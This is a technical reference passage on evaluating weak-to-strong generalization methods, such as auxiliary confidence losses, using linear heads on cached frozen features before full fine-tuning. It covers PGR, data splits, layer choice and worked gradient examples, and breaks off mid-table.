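# Testing weak-to-strong training methods on frozen features before full fine-tuning

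## Weak-to-strong training and the case for a cheap test

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine learning model learns a task from labels that a less capable model produced. Some of those labels are wrong. The aim is for the capable model to do the task better than the model that labelled its data, and much of the research is on training methods that increase this improvement.

Weak-to-strong training comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, then using training to reinforce the answers rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a future superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which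 no human could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Human labels would then be weak labels. To study that situation in advance, they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

The setup needs two pretrained models, one small and one large, and three training runs. Researchers first train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels. Its predictions on new examples are the weak labels, which can be hard (a single class) or soft (a probability for each class). Researchers then train the large model on the weak labels to get the strong student. Finally, they train another copy of the large model in the same way on correct labels, and that copy's score is the strong ceiling.

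Plain training on weak labels does not push the student to outperform its supervisor. A student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them, and Burns and colleagues expected this outcome if the training data were unlimited. The student could still outperform its supervisor because pretraining may already have given the large model most of what the task requires. The labels would then only have to indicate which task it is, and rough labels could be enough for that.

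### One complete experiment

The 2023 paper includes a small image experiment that shows the whole procedure and takes little compute to run. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, which trains a network without class labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other was ViT-B/8, a larger transformer that reads an image in patches of eight by eight pixels.

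DINO was chosen because its networks had never received a classification label. A language model's pretraining text, by contrast, may contain benchmark questions or something close to them, which could make its abilities artificially easy to draw out. DINO's features are still good. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), an overview of the method, describes strong results from classifiers that use them unchanged.

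Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, then used 40,000 of them for training and kept 10,000 for testing. Each DINO network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, which are called frozen because training never alters the network. The researchers trained only a head on top of each network, a linear classifier that multiplies the features by a table of weights and outputs a score for each class. They trained the ResNet-50 head for 20 passes over the training images and the ViT-B/8 head for five.

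AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, so something like 17,000 of the 40,000 training labels must have been wrong. The ResNet-50 head trained on those labels reached 60.7%. The same kind of head trained on correct labels reached 63.7%. The usual summary of three such numbers is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

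For ResNet-50, the PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or 4.1 / 7.1, about 58%. For ViT-B/8, the student scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so the PGR is 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. The larger network had a more accurate student but a lower PGR because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher, while its student score was only 3.5 points higher.

A PGR of 0 means that the student did only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 (or 100%) means that it matched the ceiling. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found this for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption when they tested students on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small chance differences in accuracy also change the PGR a lot. Half a point of student accuracy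 changes the PGR by 7 points in the ResNet-50 experiment and by less than 3 in the ViT-B/8 experiment.

The ceiling also needs care because it depends on the training setup as well as the network. *DINOv2* (2023) lists 79.2% for a linear head on the frozen features of ViT-S/8, a smaller DINO network, under the standard ImageNet evaluation, which trains the head on far more than 40,000 labelled images. Using 79.2 instead of 74.9 in the formula would cut the ViT-B/8 result from 41.5% to about 34% without any change in the student.

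Jeon and colleagues also reran the original pairing of AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, again with a linear head on a frozen network. They searched for a good learning rate and training length, and averaged the results over ten experiments. Their student, trained with no special method, did considerably better than the one from 2023.

| Experiment (head-only training) | Weak score | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
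|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| Burns and colleagues, ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% |
| Jeon and colleagues, ViT-B/8 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 61% |

The rerun matters for anyone who wants to claim an improvement. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, kept AlexNet and the frozen DINO features but trained a weighted mixture of 100 heads with a different loss. Their ViT-B/8 student beat the 2023 result of 64.2%, and they say the only difference in setup was how the head was trained. That difference may well explain the gain, but a plain head with better-chosen settings also exceeds 64.2%. The old figure is therefore a poor baseline, and a new method has to beat a plain student trained alongside it. Within one such comparison, the choice between accuracy and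 PGR hardly matters, because the weak score and the ceiling are the same for every method and so both measures rank the methods in the same order.

### How a head can beat its own labels

It may seem odd that a classifier trained on labels that are 43% wrong should end up more accurate than the labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simplified case, with squared error as the loss and unlimited data. Write f for the correct answers and f + e for the weak labels, so that e is the supervisor's error. A linear head on frozen features can express only some functions of the input, and training finds the expressible function closest to the labels. The error e then splits into a part the head can express, e_in, and a part it cannot, e_out. The correct answers split in the same way into f_in and f_out. With ‖·‖² for the mean squared size,

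supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖f_out‖²

The student's error includes all of e_in, none of e_out, and an error of its own, f_out, from the part of the truth that the head cannot express. So the student is more accurate than the supervisor exactly when e_out is larger than f_out. You cannot tell whether this holds from the supervisor's accuracy alone. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, only because the larger part of the supervisor's error falls outside what the head can express in the first case and inside it in the second.

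Burns and colleagues had found a similar pattern when training classification heads on frozen language-model features. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they built weak supervisors that used only some of the student's features, so the student could in principle copy them perfectly. The student was only slightly more accurate than these supervisors. They then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct labels at random, and the student's accuracy rose well above that of the labels. Given enough data, a head can't fit random flips because they follow no pattern.

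The algebra holds only while the features stay fixed, and Li and Cai note that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks it. Once training can change the features, the model may fit errors that the head could not. This is the main theoretical reason to be wary of conclusions drawn from heads alone.

### Training a head, an adapter or the whole network

Fitting a head on frozen features is called head-only training, or linear probing when the head is linear. Full fine-tuning trains all the model's weights together with the head, as Burns and colleagues did in their main experiments on language tasks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) falls between the two. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a rank-8 correction needs only about 65,500.

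Head-only training takes little compute because the features only have to be computed once. To compare ten methods on the 40,000 ImageNet images, with five random seeds for each method, a researcher would run the DINO network once on each image and then train all fifty heads on the stored features. Full fine-tuning for five epochs would take ten million forward passes and as many backward passes. Researchers can do the same with language models by storing the activations at the last token of each text, as in the probing experiments of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

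Training only a head on frozen features usually gives a lower score than full fine-tuning. On a selection of language tasks with correct labels, Burns and colleagues found that linear heads averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the task. *AdapterTune* (2026) compares head-only training, full fine-tuning and small low-rank adapters, a relative of LoRA, on image classification with correct labels. The adapters beat the head in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 14.7 points. For one small network, the margin was 0.6 points on photographs of pets and 50.8 on photographs of house numbers. Presumably the frozen features already separated the pet breeds well and the digits badly.

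More trainable weights did not always help in that comparison. The adapters also beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 combinations. However, every method used the same optimizer recipe, which may have suited full fine-tuning poorly. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the researchers trained.

### Four kinds of method and the question about their order

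This reference covers four kinds of method for stopping a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. One of them, an auxiliary confidence loss, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. In the 2023 version, the training target for each example blends the weak label with the student's current prediction, after that prediction is rounded to a definite class.

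Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly strong models, each on labels from the model before it. The hope is that several small steps in capability will work better than one large step.

Early stopping ends training before the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can, on the theory that it learns the general task first and the supervisor's errors later. Researchers can choose the stopping point by measuring the student's agreement with held-out weak labels or its accuracy on correct labels, though correct labels might not be available in a real application.

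Label reweighting gives some weak labels, such as those the supervisor was most confident about, more influence on training than others. Filtering is the extreme case, in which every label has a weight of either 0 or 1.

This setup began with the 2023 paper. Weak labels still typically recover only part of the gap, according to the literature review in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), but the best results are now far higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four older methods on chat-preference data and got a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents spent five days working on their own ideas and got 0.97. When the agents planned their own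 work, they tended to start with quick experiments that used little compute, and to run full training only after the results supported an idea's premise. One of their best ideas gave no clear gain when the researchers later tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system.

Researchers therefore have more candidate methods than they can test with full training runs. A test on frozen features takes less compute and can help them choose which methods to train fully, provided that it gets the method ranking (the order of the methods by student score) right. Suppose that methods A and B score 62% and 65% with a head on frozen features, and 80% and 84% under full fine-tuning. Both head scores are far below the fine-tuning scores, but a researcher who used them to pick B would have chosen correctly. If full fine-tuning had instead given A 84% and B 80%,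 the same test would have led the researcher to the worse method, however precise its measurements.

A test on frozen features is useful if it ranks methods in the same order as full fine-tuning, even when its absolute scores differ. The AlexNet experiment cannot show whether it does, because Burns and colleagues trained only heads there, although they do report that their first positive results with the confidence loss and bootstrapping came from frozen features. Checking the order requires running the same methods on both a head alone and the whole network, and few such comparisons have been published.

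## Setting up a comparison on frozen features

A fair comparison on frozen features changes the training method and nothing else. Every head gets the same stored activations and the same weak labels, so a difference in test accuracy must come from the method or from chance. The work goes in this order:

1. Split the dataset into four parts: supervisor training, student training, validation and test.
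2. Run the strong model once over every example and store its activations.
3. Train the weak supervisor on the correct labels of the first part.
4. Use the supervisor to label the other three parts, and save its probabilities.
5. Train one head per method on the stored features and weak labels of the student-training part. One of the methods must be plain training.
6. Train the ceiling head on the same examples with their correct labels, then score every head on the test part.

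The validation part has only weak labels, because correct ones might not exist in a real application. The test part needs correct labels to measure the student's accuracy and weak labels to measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor, which is why Burns and colleagues also saved weak labels for their test sets.

### Splitting the data

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave half of each training set to the supervisor and half to the student. They turned every task into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and half of those answers were right. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the classes were equal. Guessing then scores 50% on every task, so a useless head is easy to spot.

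In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a set of preferred and rejected chatbot replies into three parts of 4,000 each. They used the first to train both the supervisor and the ceiling on correct labels, the second for weak labels and the third for testing. Jeon and colleagues instead trained the ceiling on the student's examples. This suits a comparison of methods better because the student and the ceiling then differ only in their labels.

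A larger part for the student is not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the student gains most from an intermediate number of weakly labelled examples. It points to distillation experiments on language models in which adding more teacher-labelled data eventually removed the gain, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. A linear head is partly protected because no amount of data lets it copy errors that it cannot express, but a fully trained network presumably has less protection. The student's part should therefore be the same size for every method, and preferably the same size as in any later run with full fine-tuning.

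### The recipe for language models

Burns and colleagues' head-only experiment is a reasonable starting point for language tasks. They froze both the weak and the strong models and trained a new linear head on each, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 examples and no weight decay. They trained for up to 200 epochs (passes over the training data), stopping early based on agreement with the weak labels on the validation set. Their full fine-tuning runs on language tasks used only two epochs and batches of 32.

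The supervisor in this recipe is a head on frozen features, but a researcher can instead fully fine-tune the small model, which takes little compute, and still train only heads for the students. This is the better choice if a later experiment will use a fine-tuned supervisor, because both experiments can then share one set of weak labels. One openly available pair of models is Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, used this pair and saw consistent gains over the supervisor across 21 language datasets.

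### What caching saves

Suppose the strong model produces 4,096 features per example and each is stored in 2 bytes. The features for 20,000 examples then take about 164 MB. If the model has 32 layers, keeping the last token's activations from all of them would take about 5.2 GB, which still fits on a laptop. Keeping every token of 200-token texts would take about 33 GB for a single layer.

Suppose the researcher wants 60 training runs, for instance twelve combinations of method and settings, each run five times. With full fine-tuning, one epoch takes about as much computation as three forward passes over the data, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. Sixty runs of two epochs each therefore require the equivalent of about 60 × 2 × 3 = 360 forward passes over the data, while caching the features requires one.

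Training the heads adds almost no computation. A two-class head on 4,096 features has 8,192 weights, and training it for 200 epochs on 20,000 examples takes roughly 130 billion arithmetic operations. Processing a single 100-token text with a seven-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as many.

Stored features can be reused only for inputs that stay the same, so a method that trains on rephrased questions or freshly cropped images needs a new forward pass for each version. When the head is linear, repeating a run with a new random seed is not very informative. With the usual cross-entropy loss and an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, the problem has a single best solution, and every seed ends up near it if training runs long enough. Redrawing the split between the four parts measures chance variation better. It requires retraining the supervisor each time, but no new forward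 passes through the strong model.

### Which activations to store

Burns and colleagues used only the final activations, which come just before the layer that turns them into word predictions. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* collected activations at every layer but reported results mainly for the last, on the grounds that it gathers the context needed for a prediction.

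A head often works better on an intermediate layer than on the last one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a benchmark of text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 54,000 tests of this kind on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Moving to an earlier layer made little difference by itself. The residual stream, the running total to which each part of the network adds its output, gave results at 60% of the network's depth that were between 1.1 points worse and 1.3 points better than at the final layer. The gain was larger when they also switched to the output of the second normalisation step, which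 rescales the residual stream before the feedforward block. At 60% depth, this output beat the final residual stream for all nine models, by 2.44 points on average. For image models, the best fixed choice was the feedforward activation in the last layer. This activation usually holds more numbers per example than the residual stream, so it takes more storage.

These results may not carry over directly. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, whereas weak-to-strong experiments often keep only the last token. They also trained on correct labels, so they found which activations give a high ceiling. Activations that let a head express more of the truth may also let it express more of the supervisor's errors. Such activations shrink ‖f_out‖² in the earlier formula for the student's error, but may increase ‖e_in‖².

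Another reason to keep the final layer is that when Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, its middle layers lost their advantage and accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. Full fine-tuning also normally places the head on the final layer. Since one forward pass produces every layer's activations, it seems sensible to store those from both the final layer and one at about 60% depth, and to check whether the methods rank the same on each.

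### Labels, regularisation and the shape of the head

Saving the supervisor's probabilities keeps both soft and hard labels available, because a researcher can round the probabilities to hard labels later but cannot recover them from hard labels. Burns and colleagues used soft labels in their main language experiments. Some logistic regression software accepts only hard labels, but a researcher can still use soft labels by entering each example twice, once for each class, and weighting each copy by the supervisor's probability for that class.

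Soft labels pass on the supervisor's confidence, including confidence it should not have. Yao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, here on a scale from 0 to 2. The limit is

2√(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. A student that copies its supervisor almost exactly must therefore be about as badly calibrated. The limit soon becomes too loose to be informative, though: it is already 0.2 when d is 0.01, and 0.62 when d is 0.1.

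Regularisation needs more care here than in ordinary work with frozen features, because a penalty on large weights limits how closely the head fits the supervisor's errors, which the methods under test also aim to do. If the plain head has too light a penalty, a confidence loss might outperform it only by doing what a heavier penalty would have done. Burns and colleagues used no weight decay in the recipe above, while Mulgund and Pabbaraju used an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 on their language tasks.

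*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, followed a procedure worth copying. It standardised the cached features using statistics from the training data only, tried seven penalty strengths for each head and chose among them using validation data. In 45 of 120 cases, the chosen strength was the lightest or heaviest tried. A value outside the range might have worked better in those cases, so a researcher who sees this should widen the range. With weak validation labels, heads also score better for copying the supervisor, so the search may choose too light a penalty.

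Li and Cai's analysis gives a reason to fix the settings in advance when comparing sets of labels. It covers heads trained with an L2 penalty or for a set number of steps, as long as neither the penalty strength nor the number of steps depends on the labels. Retuning for each set of labels also changes the learner, so the analysis no longer applies. When comparing methods on a single set of labels, the fair rule is to give every method, including plain training, the same amount of tuning.

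A single linear layer is the usual head, but some researchers use larger ones. *Lost in State Space* (2026) put a small two-layer network on the frozen features of Mamba-130M, a non-transformer language model. Training became unstable immediately without a normalisation step before the head. A larger head can also fit more of the supervisor's errors, so results from linear and larger heads are not interchangeable.

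The mixture of 100 heads that Mulgund and Pabbaraju used to beat the 2023 result for ViT-B/8 is an extreme case. Each head is an ordinary logistic classifier, and the student's prediction is an average of the heads' probabilities, weighted by learned weights. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, the mixture has about 77 million trainable parameters, which is close to the size of ViT-B/8 itself.

The experiment uses a mixture of logistic heads because the theorem about student gains requires a set of predictors that contains the averages of its members, and single logistic heads do not form one. The theorem also requires the KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction. The usual loss penalises a student for giving low probability to a class that the supervisor rates as likely, while the reversed loss penalises it for giving high probability to a class that the supervisor rates as unlikely.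 The reversed loss is infinite for hard labels unless the student matches them exactly, so in practice it needs soft labels. Because the head and the loss changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

### The source of the weak labels

Burns and colleagues found in experiments on SciQ that equally accurate weak labels can give very different results. The student barely improved on a supervisor it could copy, but did far better than labels with random errors. The copyable supervisor was a logistic regression trained on 10,000 examples, using only the first k features of a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family. It then assigned hard labels to the remaining 13,000 examples. The student was a logistic regression on all the features, so it could match the supervisor by giving the extra ones a weight of zero.

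The agreement figures help to explain the small gain. The student and the supervisor gave the same answer on many more test questions than the supervisor got right, which means that the student was repeating errors. In a yes-or-no task, you can work out how many. If w is the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and a the rate at which they agree, then

share of examples on which both are wrong = (1 + a − w − s) / 2

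If a supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples, a student with 72% accuracy and 90% agreement with the supervisor repeats its errors on 24% of examples, or four-fifths of the supervisor's mistakes. A student with 85% accuracy and 75% agreement repeats them on only 10% of examples.

In another version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues took the supervisor that used the first 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random, so the labels contained both random errors and systematic ones that the student could copy. The student recovered to roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

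Labels with random flips are quick to make because they need no second model, but they are a weak test of a special method because a plain head with enough data already corrects most of the flips. They are more useful for checking the code. If a plain head trained on them is not much more accurate than the labels themselves, something is probably wrong with the features or the training.

Burns and colleagues also tried other patterns of error, apparently with full fine-tuning. When they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned those of a real weak model. In another test, they included the supervisor's answer in every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, so the confidence loss lost nearly all of its lead. A test meant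 to predict how methods will do with a real supervisor should therefore use that supervisor's labels.

### Faults to look for before comparing methods

Related examples can leak between the parts. If one candidate answer to a question is in the supervisor's part and another is in the student's, the supervisor has already trained on the question it is supposed to label. Its labels will then be more accurate on the student's part than on a clean test set, and a difference of several points is a warning sign. A leak between student training and test is harder to notice because it can raise the scores of the student and the ceiling together. Splitting by question or source passage instead of by example prevents both kinds of leak, and Burns and colleagues split their datasets this way when they halved them.

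A head can also collapse and predict the same class for every input. One head in *Lost in State Space* did this on all 1,043 validation examples. Its accuracy was still 69%, because 721 of the examples belonged to that class, so it might be mistaken for a mediocre but working classifier. Counting the predictions in each class reveals the collapse.

Some datasets are too easy to show differences between methods. With one DINOv2 network, Odonnat and colleagues got 99.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and choosing the best layer and position added only 0.1 points. At that accuracy, 0.1 points is no more than the standard error on 10,000 test images. On Quickdraw, a set of sketches, the same network started at 59.6% and the best choice added 8.4 points. In a weak-to-strong comparison, a dataset is too easy if the plain student is already close to the ceiling and the other methods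 differ from it by no more than repeated runs of one method differ from each other. Datasets can also be too hard. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out a set of human preferences between chatbot replies because no model in earlier results seemed to do better than guessing.

Finally, the ceiling may be barely above the supervisor, or even below the student. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), reward models trained with one weak-to-strong method scored on average 0.11 points higher than the strong models trained on correct labels, on the kind of data both had trained on. Frozen features make this more likely because they usually lower the ceiling. Suppose a fully fine-tuned supervisor scores 74% and the ceiling head 72%. A student at 73% then has a PGR of (73 − 74) / (72 − 74), or 50%, although it is worse than its supervisor.

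The ceiling head takes seconds to train, so it makes sense to train it first and drop tasks where the gap is small before training any of the special methods. With 2,000 test examples and accuracies near 74%, each score has a standard error of about one point, so a gap of two or three points is too narrow to rank methods by the share of it they recover.

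## Auxiliary confidence losses when only the head is trained

Plain training pulls every prediction towards the weak label, even when the label is wrong. An auxiliary confidence loss weakens that pull where the student disagrees with the label, and reverses it if the loss is strong enough. On frozen features, the loss adds almost no computation because it only changes the head's targets.

### The loss as a mixed target

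In a yes-or-no task, let p be the student's current probability of "yes" and y the weak label, also a probability. Let h be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The version that Burns and colleagues used trains the student with ordinary cross-entropy towards

target = (1 − α)y + αh

where α sets how much of the target comes from the student itself. Training treats h as a constant, so no gradient passes through the thresholding.

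Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it, instead of fixing it at 0.5. If a batch has four examples with probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.5 gives all of them h = 1. The balanced threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.70, so the first two get h = 0. This uses the fact that the classes are equally common. The balanced threshold made little difference for most models and datasets, but a large difference in a few settings.

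Balancing by batch also introduces some noise. A random batch of 32 examples from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 of each class, and the average departure is a little over two examples. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would get about two wrong values of h per batch. With stored features, a researcher can avoid most of this noise by computing the threshold over the whole training set, since scoring 20,000 examples with a linear head is almost instant. Doing the same while fully fine-tuning a large model would take a lot of compute, so if the aim is to predict a later full run, it is better to use the batch threshold in both runs.

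Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. Without this warm-up, the confidence loss would reinforce a new head's predictions while they are still close to arbitrary.

The 20% warm-up ends before the student has seen half of the examples in a two-epoch fine-tuning run, but it lasts 40 epochs in the 200-epoch recipe for heads. By then, the head may already have fitted many of the supervisor's errors. If early stopping ends the run at epoch 20, α never exceeds half of its maximum. A head-only test should therefore compare several warm-up lengths and record the value of α when training stops.

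### One example, step by step

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.7, the weak label is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, so h = 1. The student's probability is computed from a single score, the logit, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p minus the target. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the student's probability.

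| α | Target | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.125 |

At α = 0.5, training barely moves the student toward the weak label on this example. At 0.75, it makes the student more confident in its disagreement. The gradient changes sign at α = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

The threshold matters just as much. If the other examples in the batch raise the threshold above 0.7, the same example gets h = 0. At α = 0.5, its target is then 0.15 and its gradient is 0.55, so the extra term now pushes the prediction in the same direction as the weak label.

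It also helps to ask where such an example would settle if the student could fit it separately from all the others. Training stops moving p when it equals the target. At α = 0.5, the example can settle at 0.65, where the student still disagrees with its supervisor. At α = 0.2, the target is 0.44, so p drifts below the threshold, h changes to 0 and the student gives in. With a threshold of 0.5, a student can hold on to a "yes" against a weak label of y only if

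α > (0.5 − y) / (1 − y)

α must exceed about 0.29 for y = 0.3 and 0.5 for a hard label of 0. The same α therefore makes the student less independent of hard labels than of uncertain soft ones, so a comparison of α values made on one kind of label may not apply to the other.

### What the term can change in a linear head

A linear head computes the logit as v·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the stored feature vector, v the head's weights and b a constant. The gradient on the weights is

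(p − target) × φ(x)

The confidence loss changes only the scalar that multiplies the feature vector in the weight update. Suppose the example above has feature vector (2, −1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain training changes the weights by (−0.08, 0.04), while the confidence loss with α = 0.75 changes them by (0.025, −0.0125). Both steps are multiples of (2, −1), which stays fixed.

The loss can therefore move the head's decision boundary by changing the size and direction of each example's gradient. It can't make the head give different outputs for two inputs with the same stored features, however confident the student becomes. In a fully trained network, the same number, p minus the target, also passes back into the earlier layers, so the loss also affects which features the network develops. A head-only test leaves out this second effect, which could help or hurt.

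A linear head can also become more confident without changing any of its predictions. If there is no constant b, doubling all the weights moves every probability further from 0.5 but keeps it on the same side. A rise in average confidence is therefore not evidence that the loss is working. It is more informative to count the test examples whose predicted class differs from the plain head's and check how many of those changes are correct.

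Repeating runs with different seeds is also more useful with the confidence loss. The seed makes little difference to a plain linear head, but under the confidence loss the target depends on the student's own prediction. At α = 0.5, the example above could settle at either 0.65 or 0.15, so the head's final weights can depend on its starting weights and the order of the batches.

### When it corrects errors and when it entrenches them

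The gradients in the table are the same whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The loss protects a correct student from a wrong label if the answer is "yes", but blocks a correction the student needed if it is "no". Its overall effect depends on whether the student or the label is usually right when they disagree.

In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If w and s are the accuracies of the supervisor and the student, d is the share of examples on which they disagree, and r is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right, then

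s − w = d(2r − 1)

The student is right in most disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than its supervisor. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 75% and they disagree on 15% of examples, the student is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. If the student scores 71%, that falls to 53%, and the loss reinforces nearly as many of its errors as its correct answers. The benefit depends on the student's accuracy on the training examples while α is rising, so the loss can help a student with a large lead but do nothing for one with a small lead. When both models make the same mistake, the loss only makes the student more confident in it.

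Burns and colleagues' language experiments fit this account. The confidence loss made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisors.

Class imbalance can also make the head collapse to a single answer, because a head that confidently answers "yes" to everything fully satisfies the confidence part of the loss. If 90% of the examples are "yes", a head can start close to that state, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 will then give h = 1 to many of the "no" examples too. The balanced threshold prevents this collapse but mislabels many "yes" examples. In a batch of 100 with 90 true "yes" examples, it gives h = 1 to only 50, so at least 40 of the 50 examples given h = 0 are wrong.

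When classes are unequal, Burns and colleagues recommend using the weak labels to estimate what proportion of the student's probabilities should be above the threshold. If the supervisor answers "yes" 88% of the time, that proportion should be 88%. Their own datasets were balanced, so the right proportion was half. They report negative results with confidence losses on highly imbalanced data and when they left out the rebalancing.

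### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried two smoother terms, each added to ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels. One is −(p − 0.5)², which falls as the probability moves away from 0.5. The other is the entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5. (The paper prints the entropy term with the opposite sign. Minimising it in that form would push predictions towards 0.5, so anyone copying the formula should reverse it.)

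The gradients of the three terms are largest in magnitude at different points. The table gives the gradient of the confidence part alone, at full weight, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Student's probability | Hardened prediction | Squared distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The main loss has the strongest effect on examples where the student only slightly favors one label. The smoother terms have little effect on those examples, where the training signal comes almost entirely from the weak label, and act mostly on predictions that are already fairly confident. Because the terms differ so much in size, comparing them at a single shared weight would be unfair, and the weight needs to be tuned separately for each.

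A third variant sets the target in proportion to the product of the two models' probabilities:

target = py / (py + (1 − p)(1 − y))

For p = 0.7 and y = 0.3, the product target is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, half that of plain training. For a student at 0.95, the gradient is 0.06 instead of 0.65, so the weak label hardly moves a student that disagrees confidently. But it never pushes such a student further away, because the product target always lies on the weak label's side of p. In preliminary experiments, this loss consistently beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss. It needs no threshold, so Burns and colleagues thought it might suit text generation, where balancing the classes in a batch isn't practical. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no gain, which is unsurprising because a single example can then settle only at the weak label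 itself.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed α with a weight β that varies by example. Their formula is built from exponentials of cross-entropies, but it simplifies to

β = (student's probability for the supervisor's class) / (that probability + student's probability for its own top class)

β is 0.5 when the two models choose the same class and lower when they disagree, falling further as the student becomes more confident. In the running example, β is 0.3, which gives a target of 0.51 and a gradient of 0.19. If the student's confidence were 0.95, β would be 0.05 and the gradient would be 0.615, close to the 0.65 of plain training.

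This is odd, because the stated purpose was to let a confident student rely on its own predictions. As printed, the formula gives the student's predictions the least weight when the student disagrees most confidently. Putting a minus sign inside each exponential would give β = 0.7 and a gradient of −0.09 in the running example, which fits the description better. The paper reports that a growing number of examples reach β = 0.5 as training goes on and the models come to agree, but either form would produce this. Anyone who tests this loss should state which form they used.

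### Head-only results

Jeon and colleagues ran the clearest published test of both losses on frozen features in their rerun of the AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8 experiment described earlier. They trained a linear head with each loss, using the original implementations and tuning each method's settings. They also tested the losses on three datasets that differed from the supervisor's training data: wildlife photographs from new camera sites (iWildCam), tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from different years (FMoW).

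| Test data | Weak score | Plain head | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 47.9 |
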